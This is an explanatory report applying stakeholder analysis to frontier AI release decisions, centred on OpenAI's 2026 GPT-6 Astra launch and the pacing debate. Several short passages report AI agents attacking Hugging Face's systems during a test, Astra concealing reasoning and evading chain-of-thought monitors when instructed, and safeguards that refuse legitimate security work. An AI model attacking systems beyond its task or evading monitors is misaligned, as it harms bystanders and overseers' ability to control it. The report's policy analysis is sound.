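# Stakeholder analysis of the actors who shape frontier AI safety decisions

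## What stakeholder analysis is and which AI safety decisions it covers

Stakeholder analysis is a set of procedures for finding out who can affect a decision and whom the decision affects, what each of them wants, and how much weight each has or should have. Companies, governments, aid agencies and consultants use it, mostly while preparing a project or policy that they can still change. The result is usually a list of actors, some scores and a diagram.

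This report covers decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few organisations that build these models decide when to train one, whether to sell it and which functions to hold back. Their choices affect customers, rivals, governments and many people who will never use the product. A stakeholder is a person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or is affected by it. A company that rents computers to a developer is a stakeholder because it can affect a release. If an attacker uses a released model to break into a pensioner's bank, she is a stakeholder too, even though she had no say in the decision to release it.

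### From company strategy to public policy

The Stanford Research Institute used the word "stakeholder" in roughly its current sense in an internal memorandum of 1963. The definition that lasted comes from *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984) by R. Edward Freeman, an American management scholar. It counts as a stakeholder any group or individual that can affect the achievement of an organisation's objectives or is affected by it. The book identified groups other than shareholders with a stake in a company, such as employees, customers and suppliers, and recommended ways for managers to take account of them. The rival view held that managers owe their duty to shareholders alone. Some later writers also include competitors, since they can affect a firm.

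Public bodies then took up the technique. Britain's former Office of Government Commerce, for example, had its own grid, which plotted how strongly a change would affect each group against how much the project needed that group. A company's managers can put themselves at the centre of the diagram with everyone else around them, but a policy often has no such centre because several bodies each decide part of it. The analyst therefore has to name the focal decision at the outset, which is the single choice, with its date and decision-maker, that the analysis is about.

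Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, apply stakeholder analysis to AI supply chains, the networks of outsourced models, data and tools behind most AI products. They also reject the ring of stakeholders around a central firm. They argue that organisations depend on one another in a web, most of which an analyst will miss by drawing only two-way links to that firm. Their list has six roles, from the firms that supply chips and data centres to users. It leaves out regulators, whom they treat as outsiders who may intervene in the chain but have so far done little to shape it. The list suits their question, which is how someone harmed by an AI product can get the harm put right. It would be a bad list for a decision about releasing a dangerous model, where a government testing body may matter a good deal.

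How broadly to define a stakeholder is an old dispute. Hopkins and colleagues side with those who would limit the term to actors with something at risk, and they repeat an earlier warning against weaving "a basket big enough to hold [all] the world's misery". For frontier AI, this narrower definition excludes very few people. If a widely sold model can help break into computer systems, nearly everyone with a bank account has something at risk. The workable approach is to keep the broad definition, group people who share the same stake, and use scores to distinguish the actors. Scoring by influence ranks people with little influence lowest, however badly the decision may hurt them, so someone has to go back and check for such cases.

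### Three uses of the same list

Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston, in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (1995), distinguished three kinds of claim in writing about stakeholders. Descriptive claims are about how firms behave and whom their managers attend to, and evidence can show them to be wrong. Instrumental claims link how a firm treats its stakeholders to its goals, such as profit. In practice, they become advice about whom to brief early, whom to win over, and whom the decision-maker can safely ignore. Normative claims are about whose interests ought to count, whether or not anyone pays attention to them. Donaldson and Preston thought that the three supported one another and that the normative part was the core.

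Stakeholder analysis can rank the same actor very differently. For example, a small hospital might run old software, have no security staff and buy nothing from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which by the company's own assessment could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The hospital could rank high or low among those with a stake in the terms of that release.

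Judged by whom OpenAI attended to, the hospital ranks somewhere in the middle. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) are meant to prevent severe cyber harm, including harm to third parties like the hospital. But the outsiders named in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to help test the model were government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. For an adviser whose job is a smooth launch, the hospital belongs at or near the bottom, since it cannot delay the release or help with it. If the question is whose interests ought to count, the hospital has a claim to be near the top, because it would bear the damage from an attack, gets little in return, and cannot protect itself by declining to subscribe. These ranks are illustrative judgements from public statements, and somebody else might reasonably move the hospital up or down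 a place.

A stakeholder ranking made for one purpose can mislead when it is read as serving another. A chart of who has influence over a developer is a description, but under the heading "key stakeholders" in a slide deck, it starts to look like a list of who deserves a hearing. Kenneth Goodpaster, a business ethicist, described the wider problem in 1991. He argued that a purely strategic use of stakeholder analysis gives "business without ethics", while making managers the trustees of every stakeholder gives "ethics without business". The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2002 that stakeholder theory gives managers many goals and no principled way to trade one off against another. That is a reasonable objection to a rule for running companies, but a description of who influenced a decision doesn't need a rule for trade-offs.

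### The decisions and who formally takes them

Five kinds of decision come up repeatedly in frontier AI safety. The formal decision-maker for each is the person or body whose approval makes it happen. We learn little about who pushed for a decision from knowing who approved it.

Developers start and pause their own training runs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the incident and early evidence about Astra among its reasons for tightening safeguards across training. OpenAI says it made these choices itself.

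The developer also decides whether to release a model. OpenAI makes this decision under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company must have in place. OpenAI wrote the framework, runs most of the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework also required safeguards for use of Astra inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply until it did.

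Limiting access to a model is a separate decision from releasing it. A developer can sell a model to some customers and refuse it to others, or sell it to everyone with certain functions switched off. Disputes about a release are therefore often about its terms rather than whether it should happen.

The developer whose system caused an incident and the organisation harmed by it can each disclose it. Where the law requires reporting, the legislature has already made part of that decision. Developers may also disclose a worrying test result before anything has gone wrong, as OpenAI did with Astra.

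Legislatures pass laws, in most countries with the assent of a president, monarch or governor, and other public bodies make further decisions when they enforce them. For example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that the state of Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI in late August over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI makes the decision when it releases a model, but when a legislature debates an AI bill, OpenAI is one stakeholder among many, with money and expertise but no vote. A score for its power in one setting therefore can't simply be reused in the other.

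### The Astra release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. It had concluded this the night before. Earlier models had reached at most the High level. Roughly, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

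On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it declared that the model met the Critical threshold, based on automated tests and expert assessments. This was the first model it had placed at that level. It also said that the safeguards were now sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not say when it would release the model, which came out two days later.

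OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations would get access first, followed "over the coming days" by ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, outside developers and Amazon's cloud service. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identified the early group as members of Daybreak Access, an OpenAI access programme. The Straits Times reported that people on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access.

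OpenAI kept the advanced cyber functions out of the public version. A small group of testers would get them first, and a tier called Daybreak Blue would later widen access for defensive work. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk would get a model that refused more requests. Automated monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorised. OpenAI admitted that this would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defence.

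Nearly all the evidence for these terms comes from OpenAI, which chose them. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never targeted systems outside its task, while OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 56% of runs. The release page two days later gave 48% for what looks like a closely related comparison. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

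OpenAI made a more awkward admission in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release. Part of the monitoring works by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating material in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes did. OpenAI responded that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that in its other evaluations Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. That response is reasonable, but one of the main safeguards is still weaker for Astra than for the previous model.

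OpenAI has since moved the boundary more than once. On 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a separate model for security work that is available through Daybreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are at the Critical level and went to paying ChatGPT users at launch, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help and conceded that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

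PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* is more pessimistic. It says OpenAI had put on general sale abilities that only vetted teams could use two weeks earlier, so banks must assume that attackers have them too. The two accounts are compatible because PYMNTS describes what the underlying model can do, while Infobae describes what the default settings let a customer get out of it. The size of that gap depends on how well the limits hold. Infobae also reports that in early tests the new models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had, after which OpenAI adjusted its refusal limits. The capability itself is not in much doubt. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that both Astra models had completed its hardest simulated network test, though Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity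 simulation* that a setup error had given them a head start.

The running case focuses on the terms on which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The November releases were separate decisions with new terms. Later events are useful for checking a prediction made from the analysis, but not for inferring what an actor knew or wanted in early September.

### The order of work

An analysis of the Astra release, or of any other decision of this kind, runs through eight steps.

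1. Fix the decision, with its date and the person or body that takes it.
2. List the actors. For the Astra release there are twelve.
3. Record each actor's interests, meaning what it stands to gain or lose, and keep them apart from the outcome it says it supports.
4. Score each actor's power, interest and position on a stated scale, with a reason for every score.
5. Class the actors by whether they have power, a legitimate claim and an urgent one.
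6. Map who influences whom, inside companies and between companies, states and international bodies.
7. Test the result by asking experts to score the same actors and measuring how far they agree.
8. Correct for people whom the ranking leaves out or puts too low.

The order of the steps matters most at the start. Different people have power over a training pause and over a bill, so a score has no clear meaning until the analyst has chosen a decision. Interests come before scores because analysts who score first tend to rate famous organisations highly and then look for reasons. Correction comes after ranking, but it often sends the analyst back to the second step to add a stakeholder missing from the list, such as the hospital with the old software.

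## Fixing the decision and listing the actors

A focal decision should fit in one sentence that states who chooses, between what options, and by when. In the running case, OpenAI's leadership chooses by 3 September 2026 whether to sell GPT-6 Astra with its advanced cyber functions open to every paying customer, sell it with those functions limited to vetted users, or hold the model back.

A vaguer subject makes the later scores misleading. Suppose two analysts rate the power of the US Congress over "AI safety" from 1 to 5. One has a federal AI bill in mind and gives Congress a 5. The other is thinking of the Astra release, which came 27 days after OpenAI first warned about the model, and gives Congress a 1 because that was too little time to pass a law. The average of 3 is wrong for both the bill and the release. The analysts might agree completely about Congress, but a reader couldn't tell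 that from their scores.

Recording actors' positions is also useless if the topic is as broad as AI safety, because every developer, regulator and campaign group would be listed as in favour. On a specific question, such as whether only vetted users should get a model's cyber functions, a security firm that wants those functions and a bank that fears them may well give opposite answers.

The options also determine who has a stake in the decision. An actor that would fare the same under every option has none, however strongly it feels about AI. Publishers whose articles developers use as training data may have a serious grievance and would belong in an analysis of a copyright bill, but none of the three Astra options would have changed what OpenAI used or what it paid them.

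When several organisations each make a choice, each choice needs its own sentence. For example, Amazon's decision to offer Astra on its cloud service belongs in a separate analysis.

An analyst needs to know the issue to find the stakeholders, but the stakeholders ought to have some say in what the issue is. *Who's in and why?* (Reed, Graves and colleagues, 2009) describes this circularity in its review of stakeholder methods for managing land, water and wildlife. Usually the team running the analysis picks the issue, and the choice may reflect the team's own interests. In one of the review's cases, a project on the British uplands took its draft aims to a focus group and then to eight interviewees. They agreed almost unanimously that the project should concentrate on heather burning, because the government was reviewing its rules on the practice.

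An analyst of a model release can test the list of options in the same way. The three Astra options are roughly the ones OpenAI set itself. An outside evaluator might want a fourth, such as waiting until someone independent had repeated OpenAI's tests. If the decision were still open, that option would belong in the sentence.

### Ways of finding actors

Documents are the easiest place to start. OpenAI's system card, its release pages and press reports identify the decision-maker, the outside testers, the distributors and the groups that got early access. However, a company chooses which outsiders its own documents mention, so if an investor called the chief executive to urge a faster launch, the system card won't include it.

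Reed and colleagues also list accounts of major events, from which the analyst records everyone involved. An account of the Hugging Face breach adds an organisation that might not appear in any description of Astra's customers. However, this method finds only people to whom something has already happened.

Interviews can reveal relationships that nobody has written down. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares topics, lets the interviewee take them in any order, and adds questions along the way. This takes a lot of time, while a focus group is quicker but depends heavily on whoever runs it. Current staff at AI companies may have signed confidentiality agreements, so the people free to be interviewed are often former employees and official spokespeople, who tend to disagree for predictable reasons.

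The wording of the question can matter as much as who answers it. A project on wild deer in Britain began with landowners and the people who manage deer for them, because the right to kill deer comes with the land. These people had a settled idea of who counted in deer management, so the researchers asked them about the effects of deer on society, and the interviewees named more than sixty organisations. For Astra, the answers to "Who is involved in the release?" would include OpenAI, its testers and its distributors, while the answers to "Whose work or safety would change if everyone had the cyber functions?" would also include hospitals and banks.

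In snowball sampling, each interviewee suggests others, who suggest others in turn. People refuse less often when they are approached through someone they know, but the sample reflects the first interviewee's social circle. If the first is an AI safety researcher in San Francisco, the tenth may well be too. The uplands project reduced this bias by sorting its stakeholders into eight categories, from water companies to grouse-moor owners, and finding first interviewees in every category. An analyst of the Astra release could start separate chains with a hospital's security manager, a congressional aide and a cloud salesperson.

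Actors can also volunteer through an open call. This finds people the team had not thought of, but it favours those who are organised, worried or have time to spare. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited part of their panel of AI experts through a public form, and they warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. An open call also needs weeks of notice, which a developer in a hurry may not give.

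The last method is to use a ready-made list of roles. This takes minutes and helps the analyst remember actors, but the list is biased by the purpose it was written for, which may be very different from the analyst's.

### When to stop

The uplands project ended up with more than 200 organisations in eight categories. New names keep turning up long after new kinds of stake stop appearing, so it makes sense to count stakes. A workable rule is to stop when three sources in a row, each of a different type, add no new stake. Three is only a convention, and a team with more time could use five. At least one source should be a person with no influence over the decision, because experts and official documents tend to lead back to the same well-known organisations.

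The analyst then has to decide which actors to include, using stated criteria. Reed and colleagues give the boundary of a national park as an example. A model on sale across much of the world has no such boundary, so the criterion has to come from the focal decision. In the Astra case, an actor gets a row if it could have changed OpenAI's choice, including by making OpenAI expect trouble later, or if some options would leave it better off than others. An analyst who only wants to know whether a launch will go smoothly could leave out actors that meet only the second criterion, but one who wants to know whom the options would help or harm has to keep them.

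It helps to note which candidates did not get a row and why. ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, draft guidance from a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, recommends treating any in-house list as "always open". Its reason is that people can identify their own stake, while the team drawing up the list leans towards those it already knows. A stopping rule can still end the search on a given date, as long as anyone who turns up later with a new stake is added.

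Actors also change roles. On one English floodplain in the review by Reed and colleagues, the charity RSPB wanted wetland for birds but had no rights over the land. It then became a tenant on 90 hectares and could create the wetland itself. An analyst of OpenAI's November releases should likewise check the September list for changed roles before reusing it.

### Role lists made for AI

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how exposed seven types of actor are to AI risks and how responsible each type is for addressing them. They took the types from American and Australian government standards, aiming to cover every actor without overlap. A general-purpose developer "creates general-purpose foundation models", large models that others build on, while a specialised developer makes systems for particular industries. A deployer puts AI into its products or uses it in its own organisation. Governance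 actors "create or enforce laws, regulations, standards or guidelines". Infrastructure providers supply "compute, cloud infrastructure, and/or data". Users "use or rely on AI systems without significant modification", and affected stakeholders are "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs".

One panellist objected that the list needed another type, for people on the receiving end of a service that uses AI. The example was a bank with a biased lending model, where the bank is exposed but the person refused a loan is worse off. "Affected stakeholder" should already cover that person, but the label was evidently too vague for at least one expert to see this. Saeri and colleagues concede that they should perhaps have separated suppliers of data from suppliers of computing, whose responsibilities differ.

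Hopkins and colleagues list six roles along the supply chain: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries that offer services such as fine-tuning or monitoring, companies that offer AI to the public, and users. An organisation can hold several roles at once. Hugging Face would probably count as an intermediary because of its business, with or without the break-in. A water company that OpenAI's agents had attacked would not be on the list unless it also bought or supplied AI.

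The third list is in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, on how countries and companies should respond together to AI risks. It has five groups: government bodies; businesses; research institutions, evaluators and standards organisations; international organisations; and the public, users and civil society. The report assigns each group tasks according to its control over AI systems, access to information and capacity to respond. These criteria are sensible for assigning duties but less useful for finding out who influenced a decision, because an investor may control no model and still influence the chief executive.

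The table shows where six kinds of actor that matter to a frontier release would go on each list.

| Actor | Saeri and colleagues | Hopkins and colleagues | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | No place | No place | No place |
| The developer's own staff | Inside the developer | Inside the model provider | Inside "businesses" |
| Rival developers | Same type as OpenAI | Same role as OpenAI | Same group as OpenAI |
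| Third parties whose systems come under attack | Affected stakeholders, along with the public | No place unless they also use or supply AI | No separate place |
| Independent evaluators | No clear place | Outside the chain | A group shared with research and standards bodies |
| Governments | One type, shared with standards bodies | Outside the chain | One group |

ForHumanity fills some of these gaps. Its guidance includes employees, investors and possible buyers of the company, and it recognises that a rival firm has an interest in what the company does. It arranges these actors in rings around the company, from the development team to society at large. The ring for people whom the product directly affects consists of the customers' own clients and staff, so a stranger whose server an AI agent breaks into falls in the last ring with the general public.

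All of these lists center on making, selling, using or regulating AI, but a dangerous capability can hurt people who do none of these things. They work better as a check at the end of a search than as a starting point. If the analyst uses only one, it should be a list written for a similar question.

### When to split a body

"OpenAI" and "the US government" each name a group of people who may disagree. An analyst should list parts of an organization in separate rows when they want different outcomes on the focal decision and each has its own means of affecting it. If only one of these conditions holds, a single row with a note is enough.

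OpenAI's history shows why both conditions matter. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. An analyst with a single row for OpenAI could not have recorded the disagreement between the board and the staff, or that the staff's threat carried more weight than the board's formal authority.

Splitting OpenAI into six departments with a row each means that any total or average across rows counts the company six times. Each extra row also needs evidence, and there is usually little evidence about what one department wanted. Analysts should keep two parts of an organization together unless they can find a public statement or action that distinguishes them.

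Some actors fit in two rows. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models, so it could go with the independent evaluators, but it is also part of the British government and answers to ministers. It gets its own row because it may follow government policy in choosing what to test and publish. In general, each actor gets one row, in the place that best explains its behaviour on this decision, and a note lists its other roles.

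### The register for the Astra release

Twelve actors have a row. The selection is a judgement, and the reasons are there so that a reader can dispute them.

1. **OpenAI's leadership and board.** They make the decision. A public split between the board and the executives, like the one in 2023, would justify two rows.
2. **OpenAI's safety and research staff.** They produced most of the safety evidence, and they could raise objections inside the company, resign or go to the press.
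3. **Investors and cloud distributors.** Investors supply the money, and Amazon's cloud service was one of the routes by which Astra reached outside developers. They share a row because some firms do both. Microsoft, for instance, owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells its models. If a distributor began to worry about attacks on its own cloud customers while other investors pressed for sales, the row would need splitting.
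4. **Rival developers.** A competitor can take the customers whom OpenAI's limits annoy, and OpenAI knows it. Rivals also have to decide whether to adopt similar limits for their own models.
5. **The UK AI Security Institute.** It tests frontier models and can publish its findings. It has no power to block a launch, so any influence comes through the evidence and the publicity.
6. **The US executive branch.** OpenAI is an American company with government agencies among its outside testers. A request from Washington to wait would have been hard to ignore. The agencies may disagree among themselves, but one row is enough until they do so in public.
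7. **The US Congress.** It couldn't have legislated in 27 days. It is here because it can summon executives to hearings and write laws later, which gives OpenAI a reason to avoid terms that would look reckless afterwards.
8. **The European Commission.** The EU's AI Act puts it in charge of supervising general-purpose models sold in the union, with power to demand information and impose fines. Other EU bodies have no comparable role in a single release.
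9. **Independent evaluators and researchers.** They can check OpenAI's claims, although those who want to test a model before release depend on OpenAI for access.
10. **Customers, including cyber defenders.** They pay for the product, and they bear the cost when a safeguard stops legitimate work. This is the row most likely to need splitting, because defenders wanted functions that an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber may never use.
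11. **Operators of systems harmed in testing, such as Hugging Face.** They have a stake in whether monitoring catches the next agent that attacks an outside system, and the Hugging Face breach had already pushed OpenAI towards tighter safeguards.
12. **The general public.** They would suffer from the attacks that looser terms made possible, and they had no direct say in the terms.

The small hospital with old software has no row of its own. It is in the last one, where it is easy to lose.

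The register also leaves out criminal and state-backed hackers, because nobody can document their position on the release terms or would think of consulting them. They still meet the broad definition. OpenAI designed its safeguards with them in mind, so they arguably shaped the terms more than Congress did. An analyst should still write down what they might do, since the other actors' interests depend on it.

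The American states are the hardest omission to defend, since they can investigate companies and pass their own AI laws. The list leaves them out because Alabama's investigation of OpenAI had been open for only days when OpenAI settled the terms. A reader who thinks OpenAI was already worried about state prosecutors could add the states as a thirteenth row.

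## Finding out what each actor wants

Actors announce their positions, so an analyst can usually look them up. Their interests are harder to identify, because actors rarely list what they stand to gain or lose, and actors who want quite different things may back the same outcome.

On 9 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules for AI. A company might want such rules because its rivals would have to bear the same costs. It might also hope that a federal law would stop the states from passing stricter ones (pre-emption). A campaigner might want national rules because she thinks voluntary promises are worthless. A chart would list both as "in favour", but they would disagree if pre-emption were added to the bill. An analyst who had recorded only their positions would not predict that disagreement.

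### Rules of evidence

The analyst starts by writing down what each actor would gain or lose under each option in the focal decision, before reading anything the actor has said. Amazon, for example, sells Astra through its cloud service. If every customer had got the advanced cyber functions, Amazon might have sold more, but attackers might have used the functions against its other cloud customers. If OpenAI had held the model back, Amazon would have lost its Astra sales, perhaps to a cloud company with a rival model. Limiting access to the functions gave Amazon most of the sales with less danger, so it probably preferred that option.

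The analyst then checks this guess against what the actor has said and done. When the two conflict, actions that required a sacrifice deserve more trust than statements, provided the actor could have chosen otherwise. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. The suspension was presumably expensive, but because the controls required it, it is almost no evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

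Voluntary acts can also have ordinary explanations. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says his company delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to work on safety and security. That was a real sacrifice if Muse was otherwise ready to sell, but not if it was running late anyway. Outsiders can't tell which, so the delay is weaker evidence of what Meta wants than it looks.

The table ranks the usual sources by how much weight they deserve when nothing else is known.

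| Source | What it shows best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Costly voluntary acts, such as resignations or refused sales | What the actor puts first | The act may have another cause |
| Securities filings | Contracts, revenue, debts | Companies list every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits |
| Testimony to a legislature | Facts the witness knows at first hand | Opinions on policy are easy to change later |
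| Lobbying records | Which bills the actor cares about and what it spends | American records need not state which side it took |
| Consultation responses | The exact rules the actor wants | Actors may ask for more than they expect to get |
| Press statements and social media posts | Its position that day | They are cheap and often vague |

The ranking is only a default. A detailed consultation response is better than a filing for finding out which clause of a bill a company dislikes. Testimony ranks fairly high because lying to Congress is a crime, but that deters false statements of fact more than insincere opinions. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI, though he may have been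 sincere both times.

Exact figures in a company's filings can still mislead. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gave its net loss for the first half of the year as $80.7 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced about $72 billion of that loss to accounting changes in the value of notes that convert into shares, and put cash flow for the same months at plus $3.9 billion. An analyst who took the headline loss as a sign that Anthropic was desperate for revenue would misjudge what the company wants.

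The date of the evidence matters too. Positions can change within a week, so a statement from mid-September can't show what its author wanted from the Astra release on the 3rd. Contracts change more slowly, and an analyst can use an October filing to identify commitments that a company already had in the summer.

An actor's policy proposals reveal more about what it wants than its press releases do. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recommends identifying a proposal's assumptions by asking why its supporters want to govern AI, what they want to govern, who would do it and how. The paper applies this method to five American proposals. OpenAI's, from 2023, gave most of the work to its own teams, with some outside testers and a safety board shared with Microsoft. A proposal from the AI Now Institute and two other campaign groups gave it to federal agencies,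 Congress, the developers and independent auditors with full access to companies' data. Both proposals aimed to make AI safer, but their interests show in who they trusted to do the work. The paper adds that no proposal represents a whole sector, because companies, researchers and policymakers disagree among themselves.

### Developers and the argument about pace

On 12 September, nine days after the Astra release, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

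1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

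Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would take the same step. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which matters more for a release decision. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

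Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) offers one explanation for why a company would ask for a limit on its own industry. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would most like to speed ahead while the others slow down, followed in order by everyone slowing down, everyone racing, and slowing down alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the others do, so they all race, even though each would prefer that everyone slow down. A company in this position wants a binding agreement but will not slow down first.

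Anthropic's record fits that description rather well. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to thezvi, Anthropic's October filing treats pacing as a matter for the whole industry, and in it the company warns that it will lose to rivals if its models can't help build their successors. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law, including speed limits, and said that Anthropic had begun to follow some of them voluntarily. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which is hard to check because nobody can observe the sales it would otherwise have made.

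Money helps to explain the reluctance to slow down first. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, once all of it is running. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so the contract would take more than half of that. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers pay Anthropic for what they use, while many of its own costs are fixed. If it slowed down alone and customers left, it would still have to pay those fixed costs.

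A less flattering reading is that Anthropic supports coordinated pacing to protect its lead. Limiting every company's pace tends to preserve their current ranking, and the commentator Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would protect developers' commercial advantage. Some people dismissed the essay as marketing before the share sale. The existing evidence can't rule out self-interest, because a worried company and a self-interested market leader would both ask for the same agreement. They would act differently without an agreement, and the February decision suggests that Anthropic would carry on.

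Zuckerberg rejects the dilemma. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him saying that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. He argued that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies face heavy liability for harm. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote about the Muse delay. If he is right, a careful company gains customers by slowing down when it needs to, and companies don't need an agreement.

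That argument works best for harm to customers. A customer whose agent deletes her files can switch suppliers. Hugging Face was a bystander in the July attack and had no subscription to cancel. Bystanders can sue, so protecting them would depend almost entirely on liability, which comes after the damage. Meta also had a commercial reason to oppose a speed limit, since it was still catching up. A month later, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) treated Meta's arrival among the leaders as the end of any hope of coordinated pacing, since one company that refuses to join can spoil the agreement for the rest.

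This evidence concerns general interests, and very little of it concerns the terms for Astra. But rivals had reason to fear that governments would expect the same limits from them. Fortune reported that OpenAI had already had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials found that the model had abilities like those that had led to the limits on Anthropic's models.

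### Companies and legislation

Positions on bills are more precise than positions on pace, because the text of a bill exists and companies can object to particular clauses.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Supporting it was good publicity and required little change from Anthropic, which already published most of this. Anthropic asks for more in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* than California or New York law requires, including regular reports on a developer's overall risks and a published review by at least one independent evaluator. These duties would burden Anthropic, so its support for them is better evidence of what it wants.

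Amodei also opposes broad pre-emption. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he calls for a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas. He wants courts to keep their present power to make AI companies pay for harm, so that obeying the new law would not be a defence. Zuckerberg cites liability as a reason no agreement is needed, while Amodei thinks it is not enough without regulation.

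The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It favours a single national approach over separate state laws. Brockman's backing was costly, but it was his own, and an analyst who recorded it as evidence of what OpenAI wants would be confusing the company with its president.

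Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use, called safety an engineering question rather than a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He saw little need for new regulation or a slowdown, arguing that humans build AI and can control it, and that the market will punish companies that sell unsafe products. He may well believe this, but Nvidia would also sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

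Supporters of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act say the laws protect start-ups because their main burdens fall on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that this spares them extra compliance work. They may be right, since a large customer can demand the same paperwork from every supplier, even when the law doesn't require it.

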